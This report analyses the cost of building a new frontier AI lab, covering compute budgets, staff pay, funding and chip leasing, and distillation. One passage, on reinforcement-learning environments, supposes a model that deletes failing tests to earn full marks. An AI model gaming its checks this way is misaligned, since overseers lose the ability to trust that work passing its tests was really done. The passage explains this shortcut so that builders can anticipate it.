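In the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took 27% of Anthropic's compute bill, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%, or $5.93 billion. Internal use includes staff running Claude for their daily work, so not all of that money went into developing models. If final training runs took the same share of it as at the three companies above, Anthropic spent very roughly $0.6–1.3 billion on them in those six months.

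Anthropic could afford its rising costs because its revenue grew even faster. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that compute spending fell from 201% of revenue to 55% in a year. Spending on training, research and internal use still grew about fivefold. A new lab has to keep up with that growth without the revenue from Anthropic's customers.

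Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more than in the whole first half of the year. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* supports the third-quarter figure. It reports that compute costs for the first nine months of 2026 rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, including about $9.8 billion in the third quarter.

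About half of that quarter's compute was rented at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus that lists $5.0 billion for compute under short-term commitments and describes it as significantly more expensive than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. This short-term compute was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The other reason was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

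Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that the high price of short-term compute may explain why Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, mostly to future compute. A new lab has less money to commit, but if it avoids long contracts, it will probably pay the higher short-term price for every chip-hour, including those for experiments.

Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge that arose because notes that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The loss is therefore a poor guide to what it costs to run a lab.

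### Why the cost recurs

A lab has much less time to earn back the cost of a model than a factory owner has to earn back the cost of a machine, which can be spread over ten or twenty years of production. Anthropic's sales move quickly to new models. Versions released between April and September 2026 brought in over 80% of the company's revenue from July to September, according to its October prospectus, as quoted by OnlyCFO, a newsletter for finance executives. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* also reports this figure from the filing.

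Everything Anthropic had released before April earned at most $3.4 billion of the quarter's $17 billion. A model can still have value after six months, however. Customers often switch to a new version because the same company offers it, and many would have kept paying for the old one if Anthropic had released nothing. Sales were also growing so fast that much of the revenue came from new usage, which tends to go to the newest models.

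A lab doesn't always need a new pre-training run to release a new version, since it can train an earlier model further, as DeepSeek did for R1. It may therefore earn money from a pre-training run, the most expensive part of building a model, for longer than it offers any one version to customers.

Even so, a lab that stops developing models will soon have an outdated product, and competition also lowers the prices it can charge. Nolan reports that contractual discounts and lower prices on new versions reduced Anthropic's revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

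Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve its customers, was about 85% in the first half of 2026. That figure excludes research and development (R&D). Leaving out R&D is reasonable for ordinary software, because a company can sell a program for years after writing it. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's margin would fall to 55.5% if half of its R&D counted as a cost of the products it was selling. By the same arithmetic, it would be about 26% if all R&D counted.

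The short earning life also means that a new lab needs high sales to recover its research spending. By the lower estimate above, research compute for a model the size of Grok 4 costs $3.5 billion. If the lab has six months to recover that sum, the model must bring in about $590 million a month after serving costs. At a gross margin of 85%, that requires almost $700 million in monthly sales.

A new lab is unlikely to have that margin. Anthropic's was only 12% in the first half of 2025. At 12%, the new lab would need sales of about $4.9 billion a month, not far below Anthropic's monthly average of $5.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026. So investors have to pay for the lab's models until it can serve customers cheaply.

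The lab also can't wait for one model to pay off before starting the next. The simple estimate for Grok 4 was a 167-day run on 100,000 chips, about as long as the six months assumed here. While one model is earning money, the lab has to be training the next and testing ideas for the one after that, so it needs chips and people for all three at the same time.

### What the specialists do

Some of a lab's work is ordinary software engineering, but some needs people who have done it before, because mistakes in it are expensive and often hard to notice.

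Keeping a large cluster running is one example. During training, the chips share each step of the calculation and have to finish it together, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on about 16,400 chips, during which the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the interruptions.

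If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour. Engineers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that the run can restart from there. If each stop loses ten minutes to restarting and repeated work, failures would waste about 5% of the time on Meta's cluster and about a third on 100,000 chips. For an $800 million run, a third is more than $250 million. Meta's engineers automated most of the recovery and kept the run doing useful work more than 90% of the time. A lab that rents the same chips without such a team will get much less useful work from them.

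Choosing experiments well may be worth even more. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs. If better judgement had let it skip a fifth of that work, it would have saved $900 million, almost twice what it spent on final runs that year. Good researchers can often tell early that an idea won't work, or that a disappointing result comes from a programming error rather than a bad idea.

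Specialists also build the material that models learn from. For pre-training, they filter out duplicates and junk and decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary prose to include. For reinforcement learning, they build environments, each combining a task with a checker. An environment might contain a program with a bug and a set of tests that pass once the bug is gone. If the model can edit the tests, it can get full marks by deleting the ones that fail, and training will then make that behaviour more likely. Someone has to anticipate such shortcuts or find them by reading a lot of the model's output.

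Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, things people know how to do but haven't written down and perhaps couldn't. Papers usually describe the recipe that worked and leave out the dozens that didn't. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and all those that got it working had been in contact with people who had already built one.

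AI researchers have an advantage over those laser builders because they can download working code and sometimes a complete trained model. That makes it much easier to copy a published method at the published scale. Downloads help less with a training run ten times larger than any public one, a scale at which perhaps only a few hundred people have ever worked. Hiring some of those people is the fastest way to learn how to do such a run. Losing them hurts a lab for the same reason, as happened at Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence when co-founders left for larger companies.

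### What the specialists cost

Meta's offers in 2025 show how expensive specialist staff can be. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman had an obvious interest in making a competitor look desperate, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told his staff that such sums were for a small number of leadership roles and weren't simply signing bonuses. But the New York Times reported that summer that a 24-year-old researcher had accepted a package of about $250 million over four years.

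That is more than $60 million a year for one person, compared with the about $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimate, using their preferred method, for GPT-4's final training run. That annual sum is also over 40% of what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year.

Such pay can still make sense for a company with enough chips. In early 2026, Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $12 billion a year on compute for training, research and internal use. Someone who made that spending 1% more productive would be worth about $120 million a year. At Z.ai, with $216 million of research compute, the same improvement would be worth about $2 million. A small new lab is therefore unlikely to outbid a leader in cash and has to offer something else, such as a large stake in the company or freedom to choose what to work on.

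Ordinary employees at a leading lab are expensive too. OnlyCFO reports that Anthropic paid out $2.2 billion in shares and similar awards in the first half of 2026. Financial Express puts its headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September. That works out at about $830,000 per employee per year on top of salaries. The real average was probably higher, because the company was growing quickly and had fewer employees in the first half. The average also hides large differences between senior researchers and sales staff.

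Cottier and colleagues estimated how much of the development cost of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B went to staff. Research and engineering staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost when their equity was included, and 19–33% when it was excluded. Electricity accounted for 2–6%.

These models are several years old, and compute budgets have grown enormously since, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that staff are still a major expense. OnlyCFO's margin calculation implies that the company spent about $9.7 billion on R&D in the first half of 2026. If at least $5.93 billion of this was compute, up to $3.8 billion, or 39%, was left for pay, data and everything else. That upper limit is near the middle of Cottier and colleagues' range. The comparison is loose because the remainder isn't all pay, but pay seems to have risen along with compute budgets.

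A new lab can combine these figures into a first budget. Suppose it wants to spend $100 million on final runs in a year.

1. At a share of 22.6%, total research compute comes to about $440 million. At 9.6%, it comes to about $1.04 billion.
2. If staff take 40% of development costs and compute takes the other 60%, staff add about $300 million in the first case and $700 million in the second.
3. The total is about $740 million to $1.7 billion for the year.

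The lab therefore needs roughly 7 to 17 times the price of its final runs before it serves any customers. If it pays its staff far less than the leading labs do, the total falls towards the cost of compute alone. To spend less than that, it would have to choose its experiments better or copy more from others.

### Whether a small team is enough

Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees probably don't train models, so a start-up may not need nearly as many people. A company with thousands of large customers needs staff in sales, support, security, law and finance. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, which implies it had about 2,000 employees a year earlier.

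The teams behind individual models have been much smaller, and a few hundred people can build a strong model. GPT-4 was the best model in the world when it came out, and OpenAI's technical report on it lists about 280 authors. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 people, some of whom labelled data or worked on business and legal matters. MiniMax had just under 400 employees when it was preparing to go public, and Z.ai had just under 900.

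These cases are less encouraging for a completely new team than they look. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had already been running large clusters for years, so its engineers didn't start from nothing. V3 also used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute. DeepSeek's small team is good evidence that skilled people can get a lot out of a modest cluster, but we can't infer from it how many people a run on 100,000 chips needs.

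The number of people a lab can usefully employ also depends on its compute. MiniMax spent about $370,000 a year per employee on research compute, and Z.ai spent about $250,000. Anthropic spent at least $2.2 million per employee on compute for training, research and internal use, even when calculated with its larger September headcount. If MiniMax had hired another thousand researchers without buying more compute, most of them would have had to wait for chips most of the time.

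Little evidence supports budgeting for a much smaller team. Safe Superintelligence had about ten employees when it raised $1 billion in September 2024, according to Reuters, but it hasn't released a model that outsiders could compare with the leaders'. Automation may help a small team, since Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, but larger labs have the same tools and more compute to run them.

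On this evidence, a new lab should plan for a few hundred technical staff, including some who have already worked on very large training runs. A team of a few dozen might train a good small model or discover a better method. To turn that method into a frontier model, the team would still have to keep a large cluster running, build thousands of training environments and serve customers. No lab that small has yet shown it can do all of this.

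## Raising the money and securing the chips

By the estimates above, a new lab that wants to spend $100 million a year on final training runs needs $740 million to $1.7 billion a year in total, before it has any customers. It will usually start by selling shares to investors. Later it may take money from chip suppliers, rent chips, sign long contracts for more of them, arrange leases backed by debt and sell shares to the public. These arrangements differ in who bears the loss if the model fails.

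### Venture equity

A venture-capital fund buys new shares in a young company, hoping they will be worth many times more later. The company never has to repay the money. If its model fails, the investors can lose everything they put in, and the founders and employees lose the value of their shares. Investors usually negotiate the right to take whatever money is left before founders and employees get any.

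Mint describes a wave of "neolabs", start-ups that put long-term research ahead of quick profits. Ben Spector, a doctoral student at Stanford, raised $180 million for one of them, Flapping Airplanes, without a product idea or any plan to make money soon. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* reports that AMI Labs, which LeCun started after leaving Meta, had about a dozen employees when it raised its first $1 billion. The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026) covers a similar case, Recursive Superintelligence.

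The two most recent large rounds were Mirendil's $1 billion in November 2026 and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion in December. Mirendil had raised another $200 million in June, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026). Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) summarises the text in which Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced Discovery Loop's round on 2 December. The largest sum went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-leads and partly funds, according to the New York Times in November 2025.

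| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation | Staff | Product at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | – | – | Just launched | Mint |
| Reflection AI | October 2025 | $2 billion | $8 billion | – | Open model in development | Mint |
| Project Prometheus | November 2025 | $6.2 billion | – | Nearly 100 | None announced | New York Times |
| Flapping Airplanes | January 2026 | $180 million | $1.5 billion | 11 | None | Mint |
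| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | – | In development | Mint |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | Over $1 billion | $3.5 billion before the round | About 12 | Just launched | The Decoder |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | $650 million | $4.65 billion | Under 30 | None | The Next Web |
| Mirendil | November 2026 | $1 billion | Not disclosed | – | Agent platform in private beta | EconoTimes |
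| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Not disclosed | 43 | None; early results shared with a few companies | Infobae |

A dash means the source gives no figure. AMI Labs' valuation excludes the new money, so the company was worth about $4.5 billion after the round. Press reports often leave out whether a valuation includes the new money, so small differences between labs' valuations are unreliable.

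These nine rounds add up to about $13 billion, not much more than the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If Discovery Loop spent its $1.2 billion in one year and split it as in the budget above, it could afford final training runs worth about $70–160 million. A run the size of Grok 4's would cost around $800 million.

Investors accept these odds because a success could be enormous. Flapping Airplanes' valuation of $1.5 billion is a thousandth of Anthropic's when Anthropic listed. If later funding rounds cut an early investor's stake to a fifth of its original size, the lab needs only a 1 in 200 chance of matching Anthropic for the bet to break even, ignoring smaller successes and the years of waiting. Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital told Mint that the vast majority of neolabs will end up only incrementally better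 than the alternatives, which he thinks is worth nothing. Even if he is right, a fund that backs twenty labs could still do well.

A young lab also has little that investors could sell if it failed, because most of its value is in its researchers, who can leave. Mint reports that departures from Thinking Machines Lab rattled investors, who now ask founders more pointed questions about whether they want money or impact.

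### Investment from chipmakers and cloud companies

Suppliers often invest from the start. Nvidia invested in AMI Labs, Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil's June round, and has also backed Safe Superintelligence. AMD invested in Recursive Superintelligence, and Google invested in Mirendil. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* lists Google's parent, Alphabet, among the startup's backers, though Dean had left Google only four months earlier. Alphabet's venture arm, GV, invested in Flapping Airplanes. It also co-led Recursive Superintelligence's round, as it announced in *Recursive Superintelligence*.

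If the lab fails, a supplier that invested in it loses its investment like any other shareholder, but it may have recovered some of the money through sales to the lab. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips, and the chips cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker has paid $3 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. This advantage disappears when chips are scarce, because the chipmaker could have sold those chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash.

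Deals with established labs often explicitly combine investment and sales. tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez* reports that in November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. The supplier's sales then look healthier than they would if it relied on customers it hadn't funded, and if the lab fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a large customer.

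A supplier may also compete with the lab. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic, resell Claude and offer their own AI models. Sales through their cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the three companies can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models.

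Some evidence suggests that this conflict already raises Anthropic's costs. Citing an early draft of the prospectus, Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* reports that the big cloud companies increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs, so it has to get the rest elsewhere at higher cost. A new lab has less bargaining power than Anthropic, so it should negotiate chip access alongside the investment rather than rely on goodwill afterwards.

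### Renting capacity

A lab that rents chips by the hour or for a few months can stop renting them if its model fails. Its investors lose the rent already paid, and the owner of the chips has to find another customer.

In exchange for this flexibility, the lab pays a higher and less predictable price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If a lab had budgeted $800 million for a run at $2 per chip-hour, the same increase would add $240 million. Fortune (2026) points out that owned servers or long leases give a company predictable costs, while short leases expose it to scarce supply and another company's pricing.

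Prices can also fall. Around the start of December 2026, The Information reported that server sellers were offloading stock and rental rates were dropping, according to a summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* page. Amit Jain, who runs Luma AI, called this a "welcome correction" for neolabs. It is too early to know whether the fall will last.

A short notice period is also risky because the owner can usually use it too. From early 2027, either Anthropic or SpaceXAI can end their contract for Nvidia chips on 90 days' notice. If notice came at the start of a 167-day training run, the estimated length of Grok 4's, the run would be only about half finished when the contract ended, and the lab would have to move it to another cluster or abandon it. A new lab should therefore rent its main training cluster for at least the planned length of the run, plus a margin for failures.

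### Long compute commitments

A lab that commits to several years of minimum payments usually gets a lower price and a firm delivery date. Anthropic has to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033. If it spends less, it must pay Google the difference. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reports that Anthropic's agreement with Amazon has similar terms.

Tom's Hardware added up the nine deals described in the prospectus and got $782–807 billion. This total mixes firm minimums with upper limits and estimates, so it overstates what Anthropic definitely owes. The firmest commitments are minimum spending with Google, Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), plus about $161 billion in rent for Broadcom equipment, which together come to roughly $431 billion. Anthropic can leave the three cloud contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches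 them, and the Broadcom leases only after a default.

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, less than a third of that sum. The data center commitments it disclosed later total about $895 billion and run through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that more than $70 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030.

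The first year looks affordable, since Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Paying for later years depends on further growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the capacity has been delivered, and Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other costs.

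Dario Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that a lab could go bankrupt if it misjudged its growth by a single year, or if its revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold. This is because a lab has to order chips long before it knows how much customers will buy. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

Suppose a lab has $1 billion in revenue this year and expects it to grow tenfold each year, to $10 billion next year and $100 billion the year after. The lab commits to $60 billion of compute for that second year.

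- If revenue grows fivefold a year, it reaches $25 billion in the second year, and the lab is $35 billion short before it pays any staff.
- If the tenfold growth starts a year late, revenue is only $10 billion in the second year, and the lab is $50 billion short.

In the fivefold case, the lab would grow faster than almost any company in history and still couldn't pay its bills. Ordering too little is safer, but the lab then has to turn customers away or buy expensive short-term compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026.

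Anthropic's growth shows how hard revenue is to forecast. Hindustan Times reports that its revenue grew by about 140% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by about 45% from the second to the third. If sustained for a year, the earlier rate would multiply revenue about 33-fold and the later one about 4.4-fold.

If a lab can't meet its commitments, its shareholders lose first, because creditors have a prior claim on its remaining assets. Suppliers keep the chips and can rent them to someone else, but they may recover only part of what the lab promised them. They therefore have good reason to refuse a large promise from a lab with little money. A lab with $1 billion in the bank would probably have to pay a large deposit or find a wealthier company to guarantee its payments.

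### Chip leases funded by debt

A lab can also lease chips from a newly created company that borrows the money to buy them and repays the loans with the lab's rent. In June 2026, the investment firm Apollo (2026) announced the first $35 billion deal of this kind with Broadcom and Blackstone, to supply Anthropic with chips for more than one gigawatt of computing capacity.

A $63 billion deal followed in October. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that about 69% of it is senior debt, which the new company must repay before the junior debt Blackstone is providing. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company sells the chips, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding debt.

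To see who would lose, suppose 100 units of debt are outstanding, 69 senior and 31 junior, and the chips sell for 40 units.

1. Broadcom pays 32.5 units, which brings the total to 72.5.
2. The senior lenders get their 69 units back in full.
3. The junior lenders get the remaining 3.5 units and lose 27.5.

Broadcom and the junior lenders would bear the whole loss on the debt in this example. If the chips sold for 80 units, Broadcom would pay nothing and the junior lenders would lose 20.

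Lenders accept these deals partly because of the guarantee. Epoch AI explains that guarantees from Broadcom, and from Google in some similar deals, make the debt cheaper because both companies have longer histories and more varied income than Anthropic. Broadcom gets more orders in return. Campbell and Pau call its role in the June deal a risky way to boost demand for its chips, because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia, which has used similar methods.

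The chips may also lose value just when lenders need to sell them. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that Google's specialised chips, which Broadcom produces, are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. If Anthropic failed because demand for AI had collapsed, other labs would be giving up chips too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, argues that supplier guarantees can make each lender safer while concentrating risk in the wider financial system.

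Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic money for the rent. Anthropic can sell it up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The usual interest rate is 9%, according to UA.News. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price, so $1 billion of debt would buy shares worth about $1.18 billion. That discount would reduce the value of existing shareholders' stakes at a time when the business was doing badly.

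A new lab will find such deals hard to get. A chipmaker guarantees a lab's rent because it expects years of large orders, and a lab without revenue can't offer much evidence that it will place them.

### Going public

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, above its initial range of $70 to $78. Investors bought 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. Anthropic's co-founders sold about 24 million of these, so the company received about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

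Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price, which brought the total to $107 billion, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). The listing price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, or $1.1 trillion without employees' options and restricted shares. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*, and trading opened at $111.50.

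If a listed lab fails, its public shareholders lose their money. They include people who never chose to invest in it, because index funds automatically buy shares in large listed companies. Head Topics cites an estimate that such funds would need to buy about 28% of the shares in Anthropic's offering.

Raising money from the public can make a lab less dependent on its suppliers. Anthropic says the listing could give it more freedom in choosing equipment and sources of funding. It still has financial ties to suppliers, however, because AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC all took part in the private sale, and Nvidia alone planned to buy $10 billion of shares.

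Labs smaller than Anthropic can go public. MiniMax and Z.ai each listed while spending less than $250 million a year on research compute, but both already had products and revenue, which most of the labs in the table above lack.

### Why a new lab may pay more for the same computing

A company that bought chips several years ago may already have paid for them. It can keep using them for little more than the cost of electricity and maintenance, while a new lab has to buy chips at today's prices or rent them from an owner who wants a profit.

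Matsuoka (2026) modelled this difference for inference in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*. A chip's speed when generating text usually depends on how fast it can read the model's parameters from memory, so Matsuoka compares the cost of moving one petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data.

| | Old H100, already paid for | New GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $0.32 | $2.76 |
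| Data moved per hour | 6.0 petabytes | 15.8 petabytes |
| Cost per petabyte | 5.4 cents | 17.4 cents |

The new lab pays 3.2 times as much per petabyte. The whole gap comes from the purchase price, which accounts for about $2.36 of the GB300's hourly cost. Without it, the GB300 would cost 2.5 cents per petabyte, less than half as much as the old chip.

The 3.2 figure comes from a model with assumed prices, chip lifetimes and utilisation, and nobody has measured it at actual labs. In the model, the gap narrows to 1.9 in 2027, when a more efficient generation of chips arrives. It then widens to about 3 if memory prices return to normal from 2028, or to more than 4 if the shortage lasts until 2030.

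The gap also applies to only part of a lab's work. Training depends more on how fast chips calculate than on how fast they read memory, and the leading labs also need new chips for their largest runs. Old chips have less memory, so they are harder to use for very large models. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their computing, so the savings from old chips go first to owners such as Google and Meta. The gap matters most to a new lab that hopes to support itself with sales of a medium-sized model. A competitor with old chips could charge the equivalent of 10 cents per petabyte and make a good profit, while the new lab would lose more than 7 cents per petabyte at that price.

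Memory and power are also in short supply. Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary memory chips rose by around 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and that memory now makes up 40–50% of the component cost of an AI chip. New memory factories won't add much supply until 2027 or 2028. Nearly all data-centre sites are short of power, so a lab that wants to build its own data centre has to find a grid connection and may have to pay for grid upgrades.

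A new lab also lacks the large, multi-year orders that persuade suppliers to lower their prices. This disadvantage can reverse when rental prices fall, because a lab with short rentals can switch to the new price while a larger competitor is still paying the old one.

### How much computing is left to rent

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts the total in operation at the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100 chips, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, especially for Google and Meta, which use many of their chips for other purposes such as choosing what to show people in their feeds.

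A cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about 0.6% of the world total, so a new lab with enough money should be able to find the chips. But it would have to outbid companies already using them to run open-weight models, generate video and recommend products. It would also need its chips in one place with fast connections between them, which rules out many smaller data centres.

The leading labs are also taking a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's installed total tripled in 2025. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute. If these growth rates continued, the two labs would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five.

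Even then, the compute left for everyone else would be about 60 times what it is today, because the world total would have tripled every year. But if the largest training run kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would reach about 2,000 times its current size. A new lab could easily rent enough chips to repeat a run of today's size, but renting enough for a frontier run would be much harder. Epoch AI doubts that growth this fast can continue unless the whole economy starts growing dramatically faster, since spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

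## Catching up by following the leaders

A lab that can't rent enough chips for a frontier run may be able to match last year's frontier with far fewer. The leaders have already spent the money to find out what works, and much of that knowledge reaches competitors through papers, downloads, former employees and the models themselves.

### What a follower can skip

The simplest way for a new lab to save money is to use published methods. DeepSeek's report on V3, for example, describes a mixture-of-experts design that any lab can copy, in which each token passes through only some of the model's parameters. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so training it takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed for a conventional model of the same size.

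A new lab can also download an open-weight model and train it further. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) traced 770 models on a public leaderboard to 211 base models. Starting from an existing base model can save a lot of money. DeepSeek, for example, spent roughly $200,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1-Zero. But the lab then depends on another company to publish the next base model. If that company stops publishing, the lab has to start pre-training its own models with no experience.

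People who have worked at a leading lab know which ideas failed there. In the earlier example of a 100-unit final run with 250 units of experiments, someone who already knew the winning recipe might need only one 50-unit rehearsal. Development would then take 150 units instead of 350. Such a person can't lawfully bring a former employer's code or confidential documents, but it is much harder for the employer to stop them from using their general experience.

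Knowing that a result is possible is sometimes enough to help other labs catch up. OpenAI's o1 showed in late 2024 that a model could get much better at reasoning by writing out long chains of steps. Other labs could then put compute into that approach with some confidence, even though OpenAI hadn't published how it trained the model.

At the usual rate of chip improvement, any lab that waits a year pays about 28% less for the same training run, although a shortage like the one in early 2026 can temporarily cancel that saving.

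### Distillation

Distillation means training a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Ordinary text shows the student only one continuation of "For dinner we had". A teacher can supply a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 30% for "pasta", 20% for "soup" and almost nothing for "gravel". The student then learns by reducing

loss = −Σ p_teacher(w) × log p_student(w)

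where the sum runs over all possible next words w. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Each token therefore carries more information than it would in ordinary text, and the student needs fewer of them.

This version requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which a lab has for its own models and for open-weight ones. Companies that sell access to closed models usually provide mainly text, so an outsider has to train on the written answers. That still works well when the answers include worked reasoning, because the student trains on the steps as well as the solution. A lab can also use the teacher to generate practice tasks or grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

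Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives DistilBERT as an early example of distillation. This small language model kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the larger model it learned from, with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Someone has to pay for that training first, so distillation saves a follower much more than it saves the industry as a whole.

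In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's traffic concentrated on coding and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

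Anthropic says it identified the labs from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with all three labs and used the case to argue for export controls on chips, so it had an interest in presenting the campaigns as important. It acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate method, which leading labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It objects to the false accounts and the breach of its terms.

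The number of exchanges doesn't show how much MiniMax gained. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the 13 million exchanges would contain 26 billion tokens, about 2% of the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. That is little for pre-training but a lot for teaching a model specific skills. At an assumed $15 per million, those tokens would cost about $390,000, a tiny fraction of MiniMax's research compute budget. Denain and Wu mention weaker evidence about Z.ai, whose GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but they note that it could have picked this up from AI-written text on the web.

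### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Researchers summarise most of these savings as the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Most published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

At the lowest figure, a capability that costs $300 million in compute today will cost $100 million in a year, or about $72 million if chips also improve at the usual rate. But the frontier is also advancing, with the best ECI score recently rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. A gain of that size would raise a model's FrontierMath score from 19% to about 96%, if the curve is as steep as the scores of GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini suggest. A follower that waits a year would therefore get the old capability for a third of the price, but its model would be clearly weaker than the leader's. Matching the new frontier would cost $720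 million to $1.05 billion if the cost of a frontier run grows 2.4- to 3.5-fold a year.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how far behind a smaller lab will be. Suppose the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls r-fold a year, and a follower has a fraction f of the leader's compute. Its lag in years is then

lag = ln(1/f) / ln(4.6 × r)

| Annual fall in compute needed (r) | Cost of a $300 million capability a year later | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag with a hundredth |
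|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $100 million | 11 months | 21 months |
| 6-fold | $50 million | 8 months | 17 months |
| 16-fold | $19 million | 6 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold | $5 million | 5 months | 10 months |

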